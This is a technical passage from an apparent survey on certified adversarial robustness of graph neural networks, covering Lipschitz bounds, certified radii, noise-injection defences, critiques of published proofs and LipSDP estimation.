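To explain this, Koke and colleagues move the hydrogen atoms gradually towards their heavier neighbours, which makes the weights of those edges grow without limit. They compare graphs by how heat would spread along the edges in a fixed time t. Heat evens out almost instantly across an edge with a very large weight, so the two nodes it joins act as one. By this measure, the graphs converge to the coarse graph, but the networks' outputs do not converge to their outputs on the coarse graph.

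In a GCN, normalisation weakens the connection between two nodes as the weights of their other edges grow. Suppose two carbon atoms are joined by an edge of weight 1, and each has one hydrogen atom attached by an edge of weight ω. The entry of S between the carbons is 1/(2+ω), which falls from 1/3 at ω = 1 to 1/100 at ω = 98. In the coarse graph, which has only two nodes, the entry is 1/2. In a GIN nothing offsets the growing weights, so the norm of S increases without limit.

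This is consistent with the bounds derived above. The GCN's S approaches the matrix of a disconnected graph, not that of the coarse graph, so the two graphs have very different propagation matrices even though they conduct heat similarly. The GIN's growing weights violate the row-sum limit that Amran and colleagues require.

As a remedy, Koke and colleagues replace S with a heat diffusion matrix, in the simplest case e^(−tK), where K is the diagonal matrix of degrees minus A. For an unweighted graph, the edge bound for the GCN still applies because this matrix also has spectral norm 1. Flipping one edge changes K by 2 in spectral norm and e^(−tK) by at most 2t. A short diffusion time t therefore keeps the network stable under edge changes, but it also limits how much each layer mixes the features of neighbouring nodes.

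## From a sensitivity bound to a robustness certificate

A classifier gives each node, or each graph, one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. To change the prediction, an attacker has to close the margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores can change for a given change in the input, so it also limits how much the margin can shrink.

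Suppose an attack moves the scores by a vector δ. The gap between the winning class y and a rival j then shrinks by at most |δ_y| + |δ_j|. For a δ of length 1, this sum is largest when the winner falls by 1/√2 and the rival rises by 1/√2, which closes the gap by √2. If the scores are C-Lipschitz, the gap is therefore √2·C-Lipschitz, and the prediction stays the same whenever

‖ΔX‖_F < margin / (√2 · C).

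The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this result for image classifiers in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The factor √2 comes from using Euclidean distance to measure changes. In Brau and colleagues' general version, the factor is 2 if we measure a change by its largest entry, because both scores can then move by the full amount in opposite directions.

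Luo and colleagues get the correct Euclidean radius, but one step in their derivation fails in general. They combine the constants of two scores as √(C² + C²), a rule that applies to two functions stacked into one vector, not to their difference. For example, the scores x and −x each have constant 1, so the rule would give √2, but their difference 2x has constant 2. The radius is still correct because C bounds the change in all scores together. In this example C is √2, so √2·C is 2, which matches the constant of the difference.

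Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper version for networks whose last step is linear. In a GCN without a final activation, each class has its own column of the last weight matrix, and the gap between y and j depends on that matrix only through the difference between their columns. The length of that difference can replace √2·‖W_L‖₂ and is never larger. For example, if the last matrix has one row, (2, 0), its columns differ by 2, compared with √2·2 ≈ 2.83, so the radius grows by 41%. If the row is (√2, −√2), the radius stays the same. This version requires calculating a radius for each rival class and using the smallest.

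### The star with a margin of 2

The running example needs a small change to act as a classifier. Its weight matrices keep their spectral norms of 3 and 2, but the second layer now produces one score per class and has no activation, since two tanh outputs always differ by less than 2. For a node with a margin of 2, the radii are:

| Node classified | Nodes the attacker may change | GCN constant | GCN radius | GIN constant | GIN radius |
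|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | all | 6 | 0.24 | 54 | 0.026 |
| centre | all | 3.75 | 0.38 | 38.4 | 0.037 |
| centre | one leaf | 1.33 | 1.06 | 12 | 0.12 |

The first row uses the whole-graph constants and the last row uses the node-to-node bounds. For the middle row, summing the node-to-node bounds over all five nodes and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the centre a constant of 6 times the Euclidean length of its row of S². This constant is smaller than the whole-graph constant because it does not bound how far the leaves move.

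The whole-graph constant is better suited to attacks on several predictions at once. Changing a node's prediction requires moving its scores by at least margin/√2, and the squares of these movements add up across nodes. Changing k predictions, each with a margin of at least 2, therefore requires a budget of at least √k times the radius. For the GCN, changing the predictions at all five nodes requires a budget of at least 0.53.

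### What the certificate covers

Each radius applies to one prediction on one graph by a network with fixed weights. Each node has its own margin, so it needs its own radius. An attacker who corrupts the training data changes the weights, so the certificate doesn't cover that attack.

The radius is also specific to the norm used to measure the perturbation. On Cora, a Frobenius radius of 0.24 covers a change of only about 0.00012 per entry when every feature entry changes by the same amount.

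A certificate for features gives no protection against edge changes. Li and Wang, in *AGNNCert*, which presents a certification method for changes to edges, nodes and features, criticise earlier certified defences because almost all of them allow only one type of change. Lipschitz bounds can cover features and edges together, but the two attacks then draw on the same margin. For a GCN without biases and with φ(0) = 0, the prediction is safe if

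√2 · P · (‖ΔX‖_F + L · ‖X‖_F · ‖ΔS‖₂) < margin,

where P is again the product of the weight norms.

A certificate also does not show that a prediction is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a confidently wrong model stays confidently wrong throughout the certified region. A network whose output is constant has C = 0 and an unlimited radius, even when its prediction is wrong. The usual summary figure is therefore certified robust accuracy, the share of test examples that are classified correctly and certified at a given radius.

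### Why a small constant is not enough

Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by a positive number multiplies every score by that number. The predictions stay the same, and the margin and C change by the same factor, so the radius does not change. In the GCN example, dividing the last weight matrix by 6 lowers C from 6 to 1 and the margin from 2 to 1/3, but the radius is still 0.24. A paper that reports only a small C has therefore not shown that its network is robust, because the radius depends on the ratio of the margin to C.

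The same argument applies to the comparison between GCN and GIN. The GIN's radii in the table are about nine to ten times smaller because both networks are given a margin of 2, but a GIN's sums often produce larger scores. On a ring, a two-layer GIN with ζ = 0, ReLU in the hidden layer and no biases has scores and a constant nine times as large as those of a GCN with the same weights, so the two networks make the same predictions with the same radii.

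Margins should also come from the scores before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, as Tsuzuku and colleagues recommend. In a two-class example, the softmax turns a score margin of 2 into a probability margin of 0.76. Luo and colleagues prove that the softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so the GCN's constant falls from 6 to 3, and the radius falls from 0.24 to 0.18. Multiplying all scores by 10 changes no prediction, but it raises the constant after the softmax to 30. The probability margin can't rise above 1, so the radius drops to 0.024.

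### Binary features

The features in Cora are 0 or 1, so an attacker can only flip whole entries. Flipping k entries changes X by √k in the Frobenius norm, so a radius r covers k flips if k < r².

The GCN's radius of 0.24 covers no flips. The radius of 1.06 for a single leaf covers one, so flipping any one binary feature of that leaf cannot change the centre's class. The GIN's radius of 0.12 covers none. To certify the centre against one flip anywhere in the graph, the margin must exceed 5.3 for the GCN and 54 for the GIN. These thresholds double for four flips.

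A single flip may fail even when the certified radius is below 1, because the certificate covers every change of that size, including fractional ones that the attacker cannot make. A bound for actual flips can be tighter. Flipping feature i at a node changes that node's row of XW₁ by exactly row i of W₁, so the length of that row can replace ‖W₁‖₂ in the node-to-node bound. For a matrix with 1,433 rows and 16 columns, the root-mean-square row length is at most 0.106 times the spectral norm. Certifying against a flip of a typical feature then requires about a tenth of the margin that the spectral norm would require, or less. The effects of several flips add up, so the advantage shrinks as their number grows.

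The count also depends on preprocessing. If each document's row is divided by its number of words, deleting one word from a 20-word document changes the row by about 0.05 instead of 1. A given radius then covers more flips, but the smaller features usually also produce smaller margins.

### Edges

Edge changes also have a minimum size, since flipping a single edge changes A by 1 in spectral norm. On the star with a margin of 2 and ‖X‖_F = 1, the GIN's edge bound gives a radius of about 0.039, which is too small to certify robustness to even one flip.

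Since k flips change A by at most √(2k) in spectral norm, a radius r covers k flips whenever k is less than r²/2. A radius of 3 covers at least four flips, and a radius of 10 covers at least 49. For a single flip, any radius above 1 is enough.

The GCN's radius applies to the change in the normalised matrix. With the same margin and features, that radius is 0.118, but deleting the edge to leaf 4 changes S by 0.664. A larger margin wouldn't help, because the margin itself has a ceiling. Under the edge bound's assumptions, a node's score vector has length at most P · ‖X‖_F, so its margin is at most √2 · P · ‖X‖_F. The edge bound requires a margin above √2 · L · P · ‖X‖_F · ‖ΔS‖₂. Both conditions can hold only if

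L · ‖ΔS‖₂ < 1.

This product is 1.33 for the star's two-layer GCN, so the edge bound cannot certify any node against the deletion, whatever the weights and features. When the flipped edge joins two nodes that each have at least nine other neighbours, ‖ΔS‖₂ is at most 0.18, and the bound can in principle certify nodes in networks with up to five layers.

The GIN does better on this deletion despite its larger constant, because its larger scores offset its larger response. Certification requires a margin of 48.6‖X‖_F, and with ReLU in the hidden layer the centre's margin can reach 54.3‖X‖_F, but the leaves still cannot be certified.

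### A certified bound for a two-branch network

*Adaptive Branch Specialization in Spectral-Spatial Graph Neural Networks for Certified Robustness* (Choi, Choi and Kim, 2025) builds a certificate from Lipschitz constants for a more complicated model, SpecSphere. One branch of the model applies a polynomial filter to the graph's normalised matrix, and the other passes messages weighted by attention, a learned measure of how much each neighbour matters. A small network called the gate computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each output entry, and the model uses these weights to average the two branches. Training exposes the filter branch to edge attacks and the attention branch to feature attacks.

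The threat model lets an attacker flip up to p edges and also change every feature entry by up to ε. Choi and colleagues bound the largest change in any output entry by

(1 + L_gate) · [(B_spec + B_spat) · √(2p) + (B̃_spec + B̃_spat) · ε].

B_spec and B_spat bound the outputs of the filter branch and the attention branch, respectively. The versions with a tilde leave out the size of the features, and L_gate bounds how strongly the gate responds. The factor √(2p) is the Frobenius norm of the change in the adjacency matrix from p edge flips. By the theorem, every node keeps its label if the whole expression is smaller than the margin.

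That conclusion lacks a factor of 2. The bound limits each score separately, so the highest score can fall by the full amount while another rises by the same amount. For example, scores of 1 and 0 can become 0.4 and 0.6 if each changes by 0.6, which reverses the prediction even though 0.6 is less than the margin of 1.

With the factor restored, the theorem cannot certify a node against even one edge flip. Each output entry is an average of the two branches, so by the paper's limits its size is at most B, the larger of B_spec and B_spat. The margin is therefore at most 2B, but the corrected condition requires a margin above 2B · √(2p), which exceeds 2B at p = 1. Even the uncorrected condition allows at most one flip. The experiments set p at 10% of edges during adversarial training, which is 1,055 flips on Cora by the paper's edge count.

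The certificate could still be useful for feature changes alone, but the branch bounds behind it have gaps too:

- For the filter branch, the proof uses a spectral norm to limit the largest entry. On a star with 100 leaves, a filter that applies the normalised matrix once moves the hub by 10ε when every feature rises by ε. The paper's bound for this filter is 3ε.
- For the attention branch, the proof keeps the attention weights fixed when the features change, although the model computes them from the features.

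Choi and colleagues also state the theorem in a second form, whose proof has a different problem. When the gate's weights change, the output moves by that change times the distance between the two branches' original outputs. The proof replaces this distance with a quantity proportional to the size of the attack. But the distance is set before any attack and can be large, and one of the training terms even increases it at some nodes. The proof then drops what it calls higher-order terms on the grounds that budgets are small, but √(2p) is at least 1.41 for any edge attack.

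A valid bound can use the actual distance, which one run of the network on the unaltered graph supplies:

largest output change ≤ (larger of the two branch changes) + (largest gate change) · (largest distance between the branches).

The prediction is safe if twice this amount is below the margin. The limits on the branches and the gate would still need proof.

The abstract claims "tighter certified robustness on real-world benchmarks", but the results tables report accuracy under specific attacks, not certified radii or certified accuracies. On Cora, SpecSphere with adversarial training reaches 81.1% after random deletion of 20% of edges, 74.5% under Metattack at 5%, and 81.3% under a gradient-based feature attack with ε = 0.1, compared with 78.5%, 70.1% and 79.3% for a GCN with adversarial training. These gains are evidence that the model resists the attacks tested, but they do not follow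 from the theorem. A stronger attack could lower all of these figures, whereas a valid certificate would hold against every attack within its budget.

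## Average-case guarantees and noise injection

A certificate covers every change within the budget. Abbahaddou and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee, which they call expected adversarial robustness. They consider a graph drawn from the data and an altered copy drawn at random from everything within distance ε of it. The network's expected vulnerability is the probability that its outputs on the two differ by more than a threshold τ, which the paper writes as σ. The network is robust at level γ if this probability is at most γ.

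### From a Lipschitz bound to a probability

The step from a Lipschitz bound to γ uses Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative exceeds τ with probability at most its average divided by τ. If the average output change is 0.2, for example, at most 20% of the altered graphs can move the output by more than 1, because a larger share would push the average above 0.2. A Lipschitz constant C limits every output change to Cε, so the average is at most Cε too. This gives

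probability(output change > τ) ≤ γ = Cε/τ.

All the theorems of Abbahaddou and colleagues end with this step, with their own bounds in place of Cε.

For a single graph, the step adds nothing to the Lipschitz bound. If γ is below 1, the Lipschitz bound already rules out any change above τ, and if γ is 1 or more, the theorem is trivial because no probability exceeds 1. For the GCN on the four-leaf star, C = 6. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.1, γ is 0.6, so the theorem allows up to 60% of changes to move the output by more than 1. But no change can move it by more than 0.6, so the true probability is zero. With ε = 0.2, γ is 1.2, which is above any possible probability.

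Moving the scores by more than τ also does not necessarily change the predicted label. If τ is set to margin/√2, the smallest score movement that can change the prediction, the condition γ < 1 becomes ε < margin/(√2 · C), where the right-hand side is the certified radius.

### Where an average can help

Averaging over many graphs can give a γ that is neither trivial nor empty, because C may differ between graphs. Suppose 90% of a dataset consists of five-node rings and 10% of complete graphs on five nodes. For the two-layer GIN with weights 3 and 2, C is 54 for the rings and 150 for the complete graphs, so its average over the dataset is 63.6. With ε = 0.01 and τ = 1, Markov's inequality limits the vulnerability to about 64%.

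Counting the graphs with Cε above τ never gives a worse limit than averaging C, and it gives a better one even here. On a ring the output moves by at most 0.54, so only the complete graphs can exceed the threshold, and the vulnerability is at most 10%. Datasets such as Cora consist of one graph, so there is nothing to average over.

A real gain requires a bound on the average change that is smaller than the worst case. For random feature changes, such a bound is easy to derive. Suppose the sign of each entry of ΔX is random and all entries in a row have the same average square. Then multiplying a row by W₁ changes its root-mean-square length by a factor of ‖W₁‖_F/√K, where K is the number of features. For Cora, with K = 1,433 and 16 hidden features, this factor is at most 0.106 times ‖W₁‖₂, as in the bound for binary features. The GCN's S doesn't increase the total, and the second layer multiplies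 it by at most ‖W₂‖₂. The root-mean-square output change is therefore at most

0.106 · ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · ‖ΔX‖_F,

about a tenth of the worst-case bound. If the worst-case bound is 5τ, γ is 5 and the published form of the guarantee is empty. Markov's inequality for the squared change, by contrast, limits the probability to (0.106 × 5)² ≈ 28%.

We can also use γ to rank networks. With the same graph, budget and threshold, a smaller γ means a smaller C. As with C, the ranking is fair only if the networks' scores have comparable scales.

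### Estimating the probability by sampling

Abbahaddou and colleagues also estimate the vulnerability directly. For each graph, their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Draw a length r between 0 and ε, with density K · r^(K−1)/ε^K.
2. Give one node a feature change of length r and every other node a change of random length up to r.
3. Choose the directions of these changes at random and run the network on the altered features.
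4. Record whether the output moved by more than τ.

The share of runs that exceed τ estimates the probability. The experiments use 100 samples per graph and ε = 10, and divide output distances by 2√n to scale them to between 0 and 1. The method works for any network and needs no Lipschitz bound. GCORN, the authors' own network, has the lowest estimated vulnerability on Cora and on OGBN-Arxiv, a larger citation graph. On three graph-classification datasets, GCORN and its competitors have nearly identical values.

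With many features, almost all the volume of a ball lies near its surface. For K = 1,433, more than 99% of the draws have r within 0.4% of ε, so the procedure rarely tests small changes. The budget is also large, since a change of length 10 is more than twice as long as the feature vector of a document with 20 recorded words, which has length √20 ≈ 4.5 before normalisation. The estimate therefore measures how well a network withstands heavy random noise.

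One hundred independent samples are enough for that purpose. The standard error for one graph is at most 0.05, and Abbahaddou and colleagues found that the spread of their estimates on Cora barely changed beyond 40 samples. But sampling can't rule out rare failures. If none of 100 samples exceeds τ, the true probability of exceeding it could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The samples also do not cover the space. Abbahaddou and colleagues give a formula for how many samples are needed for a 95% chance that at least one lands in a smaller ball inside the budget. For K = 1,433, a ball with 99% of the full radius requires about 5.4 million samples, and one with half the radius requires more than 10⁴³¹. An attacker who follows the gradient does not need to search at random.

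### Average-case and worst-case robustness

Abbahaddou and colleagues claim that a network robust on average at level γ is also robust in the worst case at the same level. Ennadir and colleagues make the same claim for their own measure, the average distance between the original and altered outputs. Both groups argue that because the worst attacks are a subset of all permitted changes, the risk on this subset cannot exceed the risk on the whole set. Abbahaddou's thesis, *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, repeats the lemma unchanged.

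The conclusion doesn't follow, because a subset can have a higher average than the full set. If 99 of 100 altered graphs leave the output unchanged and one changes it by 1, the average change is 0.01 over all 100 graphs but 1 over the subset containing only that one graph.

The probabilistic version has a similar flaw. The overall vulnerability is an upper bound on the chance that a random change is one of the worst attacks and also moves the output beyond τ. But this chance is small partly because random draws rarely hit the worst attacks, whereas an attacker chooses them deliberately.

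The gap between average-case and worst-case robustness can be large even in a very simple network, such as one isolated node with 1,433 features, a single weight vector of length 1 and no activation. An attacker who changes the features by ε along the weight vector moves the output by ε. A random change of the same length moves it by only about ε/√1433 ≈ 0.026ε. If the threshold is τ = ε/2, a random change moves the output past it with probability below 10⁻⁸⁰, but the attacker can move the output by twice the threshold.

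The lemma of Abbahaddou and colleagues holds under another reading of their definition. The formula specifies how to draw the original graph but not the altered one, so it could mean the share of graphs for which at least one permitted change exceeds τ. The lemma is then true by definition, because this quantity averages over graphs but takes the worst case over attacks. Under this reading, however, their estimate would measure the wrong quantity and could be far too low, because they draw the altered copies at random.

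The bounds in the theorems do not need the lemma. A Lipschitz bound limits the output change for every permitted attack, and the proof takes an average only in its last step, so omitting that step leaves a worst-case guarantee. No such bound supports the sampled estimates. Abbahaddou and colleagues recommend them as a "security checkpoint" against unknown attack distributions, but a low estimate is evidence of robustness only against attacks that resemble the random changes tested.

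### Gaussian noise in a hidden layer

NoisyGNN, a defence by Ennadir and colleagues, adds Gaussian noise at a chosen layer during both training and prediction. The same input therefore gives a different output on each run, and an attack succeeds only if it shifts the distribution of outputs enough.

The approach follows *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (2019), in which Pinot, Meunier and colleagues prove robustness for noise from the exponential family, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. They measure the shift by the Rényi divergence and also bound the loss of accuracy under attack. Ennadir and colleagues apply the approach to graphs using the KL divergence, a limiting case of the Rényi divergence. They add noise only at selected layers because earlier work found that noise at every layer can stop a network from generalising.

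The divergence is at most m²/(2β), where β is the variance of the noise and m is how far the attack moves the noiseless values at the layer where the noise is added. For noise at the output, a Lipschitz bound with constant C limits m to Cε under an attack budget of ε, so the divergence is at most (Cε)²/(2β).

The noise variance matters only relative to the size of the node vectors. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, doubling W₁ and halving W₂ leaves the noiseless network unchanged. But with noise of fixed variance between the layers, the signal is twice as large relative to the noise, and an attack causes four times the divergence. Training can therefore weaken the defence by enlarging the weights before the noisy layer. Raising β reduces the divergence, but too much noise makes the predictions random. Ennadir and colleagues choose β using validation data.

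### From a divergence to a label

Ennadir and colleagues stop at the KL divergence, which doesn't yet show that a label is safe. The missing link is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions can give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality limits it to the square root of half the KL divergence, which for Gaussian noise gives

total variation ≤ m / (2√β).

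If an attack changes the noiseless output by 0.5 and β = 1, the KL divergence is 0.125, so the total variation distance is at most 0.25. The probability that the network predicts class y can therefore fall by at most 0.25. If the network predicted y in 80% of runs before the attack, it still does so in at least 55%, and y remains the most likely label.

With more than two classes, the probability of y can fall by up to 0.25 while another class's rises by the same amount, so y remains the predicted class if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than 0.5. For Gaussian noise, the total variation distance has an exact formula, which gives 0.197 here and reduces the required gap to about 0.39.

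This guarantee applies to the most likely label over many runs. A network that chooses y 80% of the time gives a different label in one run out of five, so using the guarantee requires repeated runs to estimate the probabilities.

Since a lead in probability can't exceed 1, the argument using Pinsker's inequality works only if m is below √β. On the star, with β = 1, noise added at the output and a feature budget of 0.1, the GCN's output changes by at most 0.6, so a lead above 0.6 is enough. The GIN's output can change by up to 5.4, so no lead is large enough for the argument to work.

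Edge attacks are harder to certify against. With ‖X‖_F = 1, the GCN's bound for deleting the edge to leaf 4 is 7.97. Even with the exact formula, certifying a label from this bound requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 5.9 in every output entry. The entire noiseless output has size at most 6, so the noise would obscure it.

### Accuracy under edge attacks

Ennadir and colleagues test NoisyGNN on the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, and on PolBlogs, a network of political blogs without node features. The models have two layers, and each result is an average over ten runs. Three attacks change up to 5% or 10% of the edges. Mettack and PGD use optimisation to search for harmful changes, while DICE removes edges within classes and adds edges between them.

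The competing defences are GNNGuard, which prunes suspicious edges; GNN-Jaccard, which removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features; GNN-SVD, which replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation; and RGCN, which represents hidden node vectors as Gaussian distributions. The table gives accuracies in per cent after Mettack has changed 10% of the edges:

| Dataset | Noisy GCN | Best other defence, GCN | Noisy GIN | Best other defence, GIN |
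|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 74.5 | 76.7 (GNN-Jaccard) | 76.7 | 76.4 (GNN-Jaccard) |
| CiteSeer | 70.4 | 70.0 (GNNGuard) | 69.2 | 70.2 (GNN-Jaccard) |
| PubMed | 73.3 | 84.1 (GNNGuard) | 78.9 | 81.6 (GNN-SVD) |
| PolBlogs | 73.4 | 84.8 (GNN-SVD) | 92.8 | 92.5 (GNNGuard) |

The noisy GCN trails by about 11 points on PubMed and PolBlogs. It does better against the PGD and DICE attacks. On Cora and CiteSeer, it has the highest accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of attack and budget, though never by more than 1.6 points. On PolBlogs, GNN-SVD again has higher accuracy under PGD at a 10% budget, 80.2% to 77.6%.

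Speed is a clearer advantage. Adding noise requires only random draws, and training on PubMed took 2.4 seconds, compared with 731 seconds for GNNGuard. The noise also reduces accuracy only slightly on unaltered graphs. On Cora, the noisy GCN reached 83.2%, close to the best result of 83.5%.

A second experiment measures how much the noise itself contributes, which the main table doesn't show because it has no undefended networks. It adds noise to GNNGuard and GNN-Jaccard under a stronger Mettack attack on 25% of the edges. Accuracy rose in all ten reported comparisons, by 0.9 to 4.4 points. On Cora, for example, the GCN with GNNGuard improved from 69.5% to 72.4%.

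Abbahaddou and colleagues provide a rough baseline for the main table. Under Mettack at 10%, their undefended GCN scored 73.0% on Cora, 63.2% on CiteSeer and 60.7% on PubMed, or 1.5, 7.2 and 12.6 points below the noisy GCN. The two papers share authors and basic settings, and their GNNGuard results on these datasets differ by at most about 1.2 points.

The same comparison favours the undefended GCN for feature attacks on OGBN-Arxiv. Ennadir and colleagues report 64.9% accuracy for the noisy GCN under PGD, ahead of all three competing defences. But Abbahaddou and colleagues report 67.5% for an undefended GCN. Their undefended GCN also scores more than 2 percentage points higher than the noisy GCN at both strengths of the random-noise attack. The papers give identical accuracies for two of the competing defences, so the tests appear to be the same. If they are, injecting noise reduced accuracy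 under every feature attack tested on this dataset.

### Is the GCN more robust than the GIN?

Ennadir and colleagues infer from the GCN's smaller bound that it withstands edge attacks better than the GIN, but their own results often suggest the opposite. The noisy GIN was more accurate than the noisy GCN in all eight PGD settings and in five of the eight Mettack settings. The gap is largest on PolBlogs, where both networks reach about 95% without an attack. After Mettack changes 10% of the edges, the GIN scores 92.8% and the GCN 73.4%. With GNNGuard instead of noise, the gap is even larger, with the GIN at 92.5% and the GCN at 68.7%.

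Undefended networks show a similar pattern for feature attacks. In the experiments of Abbahaddou and colleagues on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, the GIN outperformed the GCN in six of nine settings. Under the stronger random noise on Cora, the GIN scored 54.5% and the GCN scored 41.7%.

The bounds could not have settled the question. For any real edge flip, ε is at least 1, which makes the published GCN bound at least as large as the limit set by the sizes of the two outputs. The GIN bound is larger but can be informative. For the deleted leaf edge on the star, the corrected GIN bound is 42‖X‖_F, while the sizes of the two outputs alone allow a change of almost 99‖X‖_F.

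The accuracies do not prove that the GIN is more robust either. In a related experiment, Abbahaddou and colleagues generated Mettack's edge changes using a GCN as a stand-in for the target network. If Ennadir and colleagues did the same, the attack was tailored to the GCN, and the GIN may have done well only because the changes transferred poorly to it. A fair comparison would attack each network with changes optimised against it.

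## How loose the bounds are, and what other methods certify

If the bound on C is ten times too large, every certified radius is ten times too small. The product bound is too large because multiplying the layers' norms assumes that the change each layer stretches most comes out in the direction the next layer stretches most. It also assumes that every activation is at its steepest slope.

### Directions that do not line up

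The product bound for two weight matrices with the running example's norms of 3 and 2 is 6, but the norm of their product can be much smaller. For example, suppose the matrices act on two features, W₁ has rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.3), and W₂ has rows (0.2, 0) and (0, 2). W₁ stretches the first feature and W₂ shrinks it, while the reverse happens to the second feature. W₁W₂ multiplies both features by 0.6, so its norm is 0.6.

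In a two-layer GCN with these weights and tanh, the features never mix, and the true Lipschitz constant is also 0.6 on every graph. A node with a margin of 2 then has a radius of 2.36, while the product bound certifies only 0.24.

This example is extreme because the two strong directions are perpendicular. If they were at 45° to each other, with the same stretching factors, the norm of W₁W₂ would be 4.28. In wide layers, however, two randomly chosen directions are almost perpendicular.

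Scaman and Virmaux calculate how loose the product bound is if each weight matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random and independent. Activation slopes between 0 and 1 can partly align two such directions by switching off the units where their entries have opposite signs. In wide layers, even the best choice of slopes keeps only 1/π of the product at each activation layer. With five weight matrices and four activation layers between them, the product bound would be about π⁴ ≈ 97 times too large.

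They also measured the gap on trained ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With so few inputs, a grid search comes close to the true constant. SeqLip, their refinement, optimises the slopes between each pair of neighbouring matrices separately.

| Layers | Grid search | SeqLip | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.56 | 21.5 | 33.0 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 72.9 | 134 |
| 7 | 6.51 | 130 | 295 |
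| 10 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

The product bound is about five times too large with four layers and over 1,100 times too large with ten. For AlexNet, SeqLip lowers the bound from 36 million to 5.5 million, but nobody knows how far either figure is above the true constant.

Biases can make the slack from the activations just as large. On a single isolated node, the GCN tanh(2 tanh(3x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 6. Adding a bias of 5 inside the outer tanh leaves the product bound at 6. But the inputs to the outer tanh are then all above 3, where its slope is at most 0.01, so the true constant is below 0.06.

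### Why nobody computes the exact constant

A ReLU unit is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. The network is linear wherever the pattern of active units stays the same, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among the linear maps for the patterns that occur.

Scaman and Virmaux prove that finding this maximum is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can find it in polynomial time for every network. Their proof uses a network that sums its hidden units, so its gradient is the sum of the active units' weight vectors. They choose the weights so that every combination of active units occurs for some input. Finding the constant then means finding the subset of vectors with the longest sum. Twenty units have about a million subsets, and 100 units have about 10³⁰.

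*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the result to every p-norm and shows that, under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption, the exponent in the running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs. The problem is manageable with few inputs, as in the grid search above, but Cora has 3.9 million feature entries.

In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020), Jordan and Dimakis prove that, for two common norms, even approximating the constant to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the number of inputs is hard. All these results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may be easier.

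### LipSDP

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) tightens the bound with a method called LipSDP. The method uses only the limits on the activation's slope, and searches for the best bound of a certain form that follows from them. If the slope is between 0 and 1 and the activation's input changes by d, its output changes by some r between 0 and d, so r(d − r) ≥ 0.

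A small ReLU network shows how this helps. It feeds x and −x to two hidden units and adds their outputs, which gives |x|. Both weight vectors have length √2, so the product bound is 2, although the true constant is 1. Let x change by Δ and the outputs of the two units by r₁ and r₂. Expanding the squares confirms that

Δ² − (r₁ + r₂)² = (Δ − r₁ + r₂)² + 2r₁(Δ − r₁) + 2r₂(−Δ − r₂).

The first term on the right is a square, and the slope limits make the other two nonnegative. The output change r₁ + r₂ is therefore at most Δ, which proves a Lipschitz bound of 1.

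LipSDP searches for such proofs automatically. It gives each hidden unit a multiplier λ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest ρ for which

ρ · ‖input change‖² − ‖output change‖² − (the sum over hidden units of 2λ · r(d − r))

is never negative, whatever the values of the input change and the r's. In the example, ρ and both multipliers are 1. The requirement says that a certain symmetric matrix, whose entries depend linearly on ρ and the multipliers, has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a type of problem that solvers can take to its global optimum. The Lipschitz bound is √ρ.

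LipSDP's bound can still be loose. If the small network subtracts its hidden units instead of adding them, it computes x, and its true Lipschitz constant is again 1. LipSDP returns 2 because the slope limits allow both units to be active at once. With tanh in place of ReLU, the same network computes 2 tanh(x), so the bound of 2 is exact.

This network is also a counterexample to the paper by Fazlyab and colleagues, which treats the norm of the product of all the weight matrices as a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. Here that norm is 2, but the ReLU network's true constant is 1. The norm is a lower bound only on the results of methods like LipSDP, whose bounds must also hold for a linear activation.

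The most accurate version of LipSDP is wrong for a different reason. It adds constraints that wrongly apply the slope limits to the differences d₁ − d₂ and r₁ − r₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the changes in two hidden units' inputs and r₁ and r₂ are the changes in their outputs. For example, if the inputs of two ReLUs both rise by 1, one from 0 and the other from −2, the first output rises by 1 and the second stays at 0, so d₁ − d₂ is 0 but r₁ − r₂ is 1. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) gives a network with a true constant of about 1 for which this version returns an arbitrarily small value as its upper bound. The version with a separate multiplier for each unit is valid, as is one that uses a single multiplier per layer and takes less computation.

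For a network with one hidden layer, the version with one multiplier per unit took 5 seconds with 500 units and 735 seconds with 3,000. For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into blocks of a few layers and multiply the blocks' bounds, which makes the result somewhat looser. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) splits the network into single layers. Each layer's program then returns the square of that layer's spectral norm, so the result is the product bound again.

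### LipSDP on a growing graph

A GCN written as an ordinary network has a separate hidden unit for every feature at every node, so Cora's 2,708 nodes with 16 hidden features each give 43,328 units. ul Abdeen and colleagues report that the time for their semidefinite step grows with the cube of the number of units, which is close to the growth in Fazlyab and colleagues' timings. At that rate, Cora would take about 26 days even if the problem fitted in memory. A molecule with 18 atoms and 32 hidden features per atom has 576 units, few enough for the computation to be feasible. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the product of norms.

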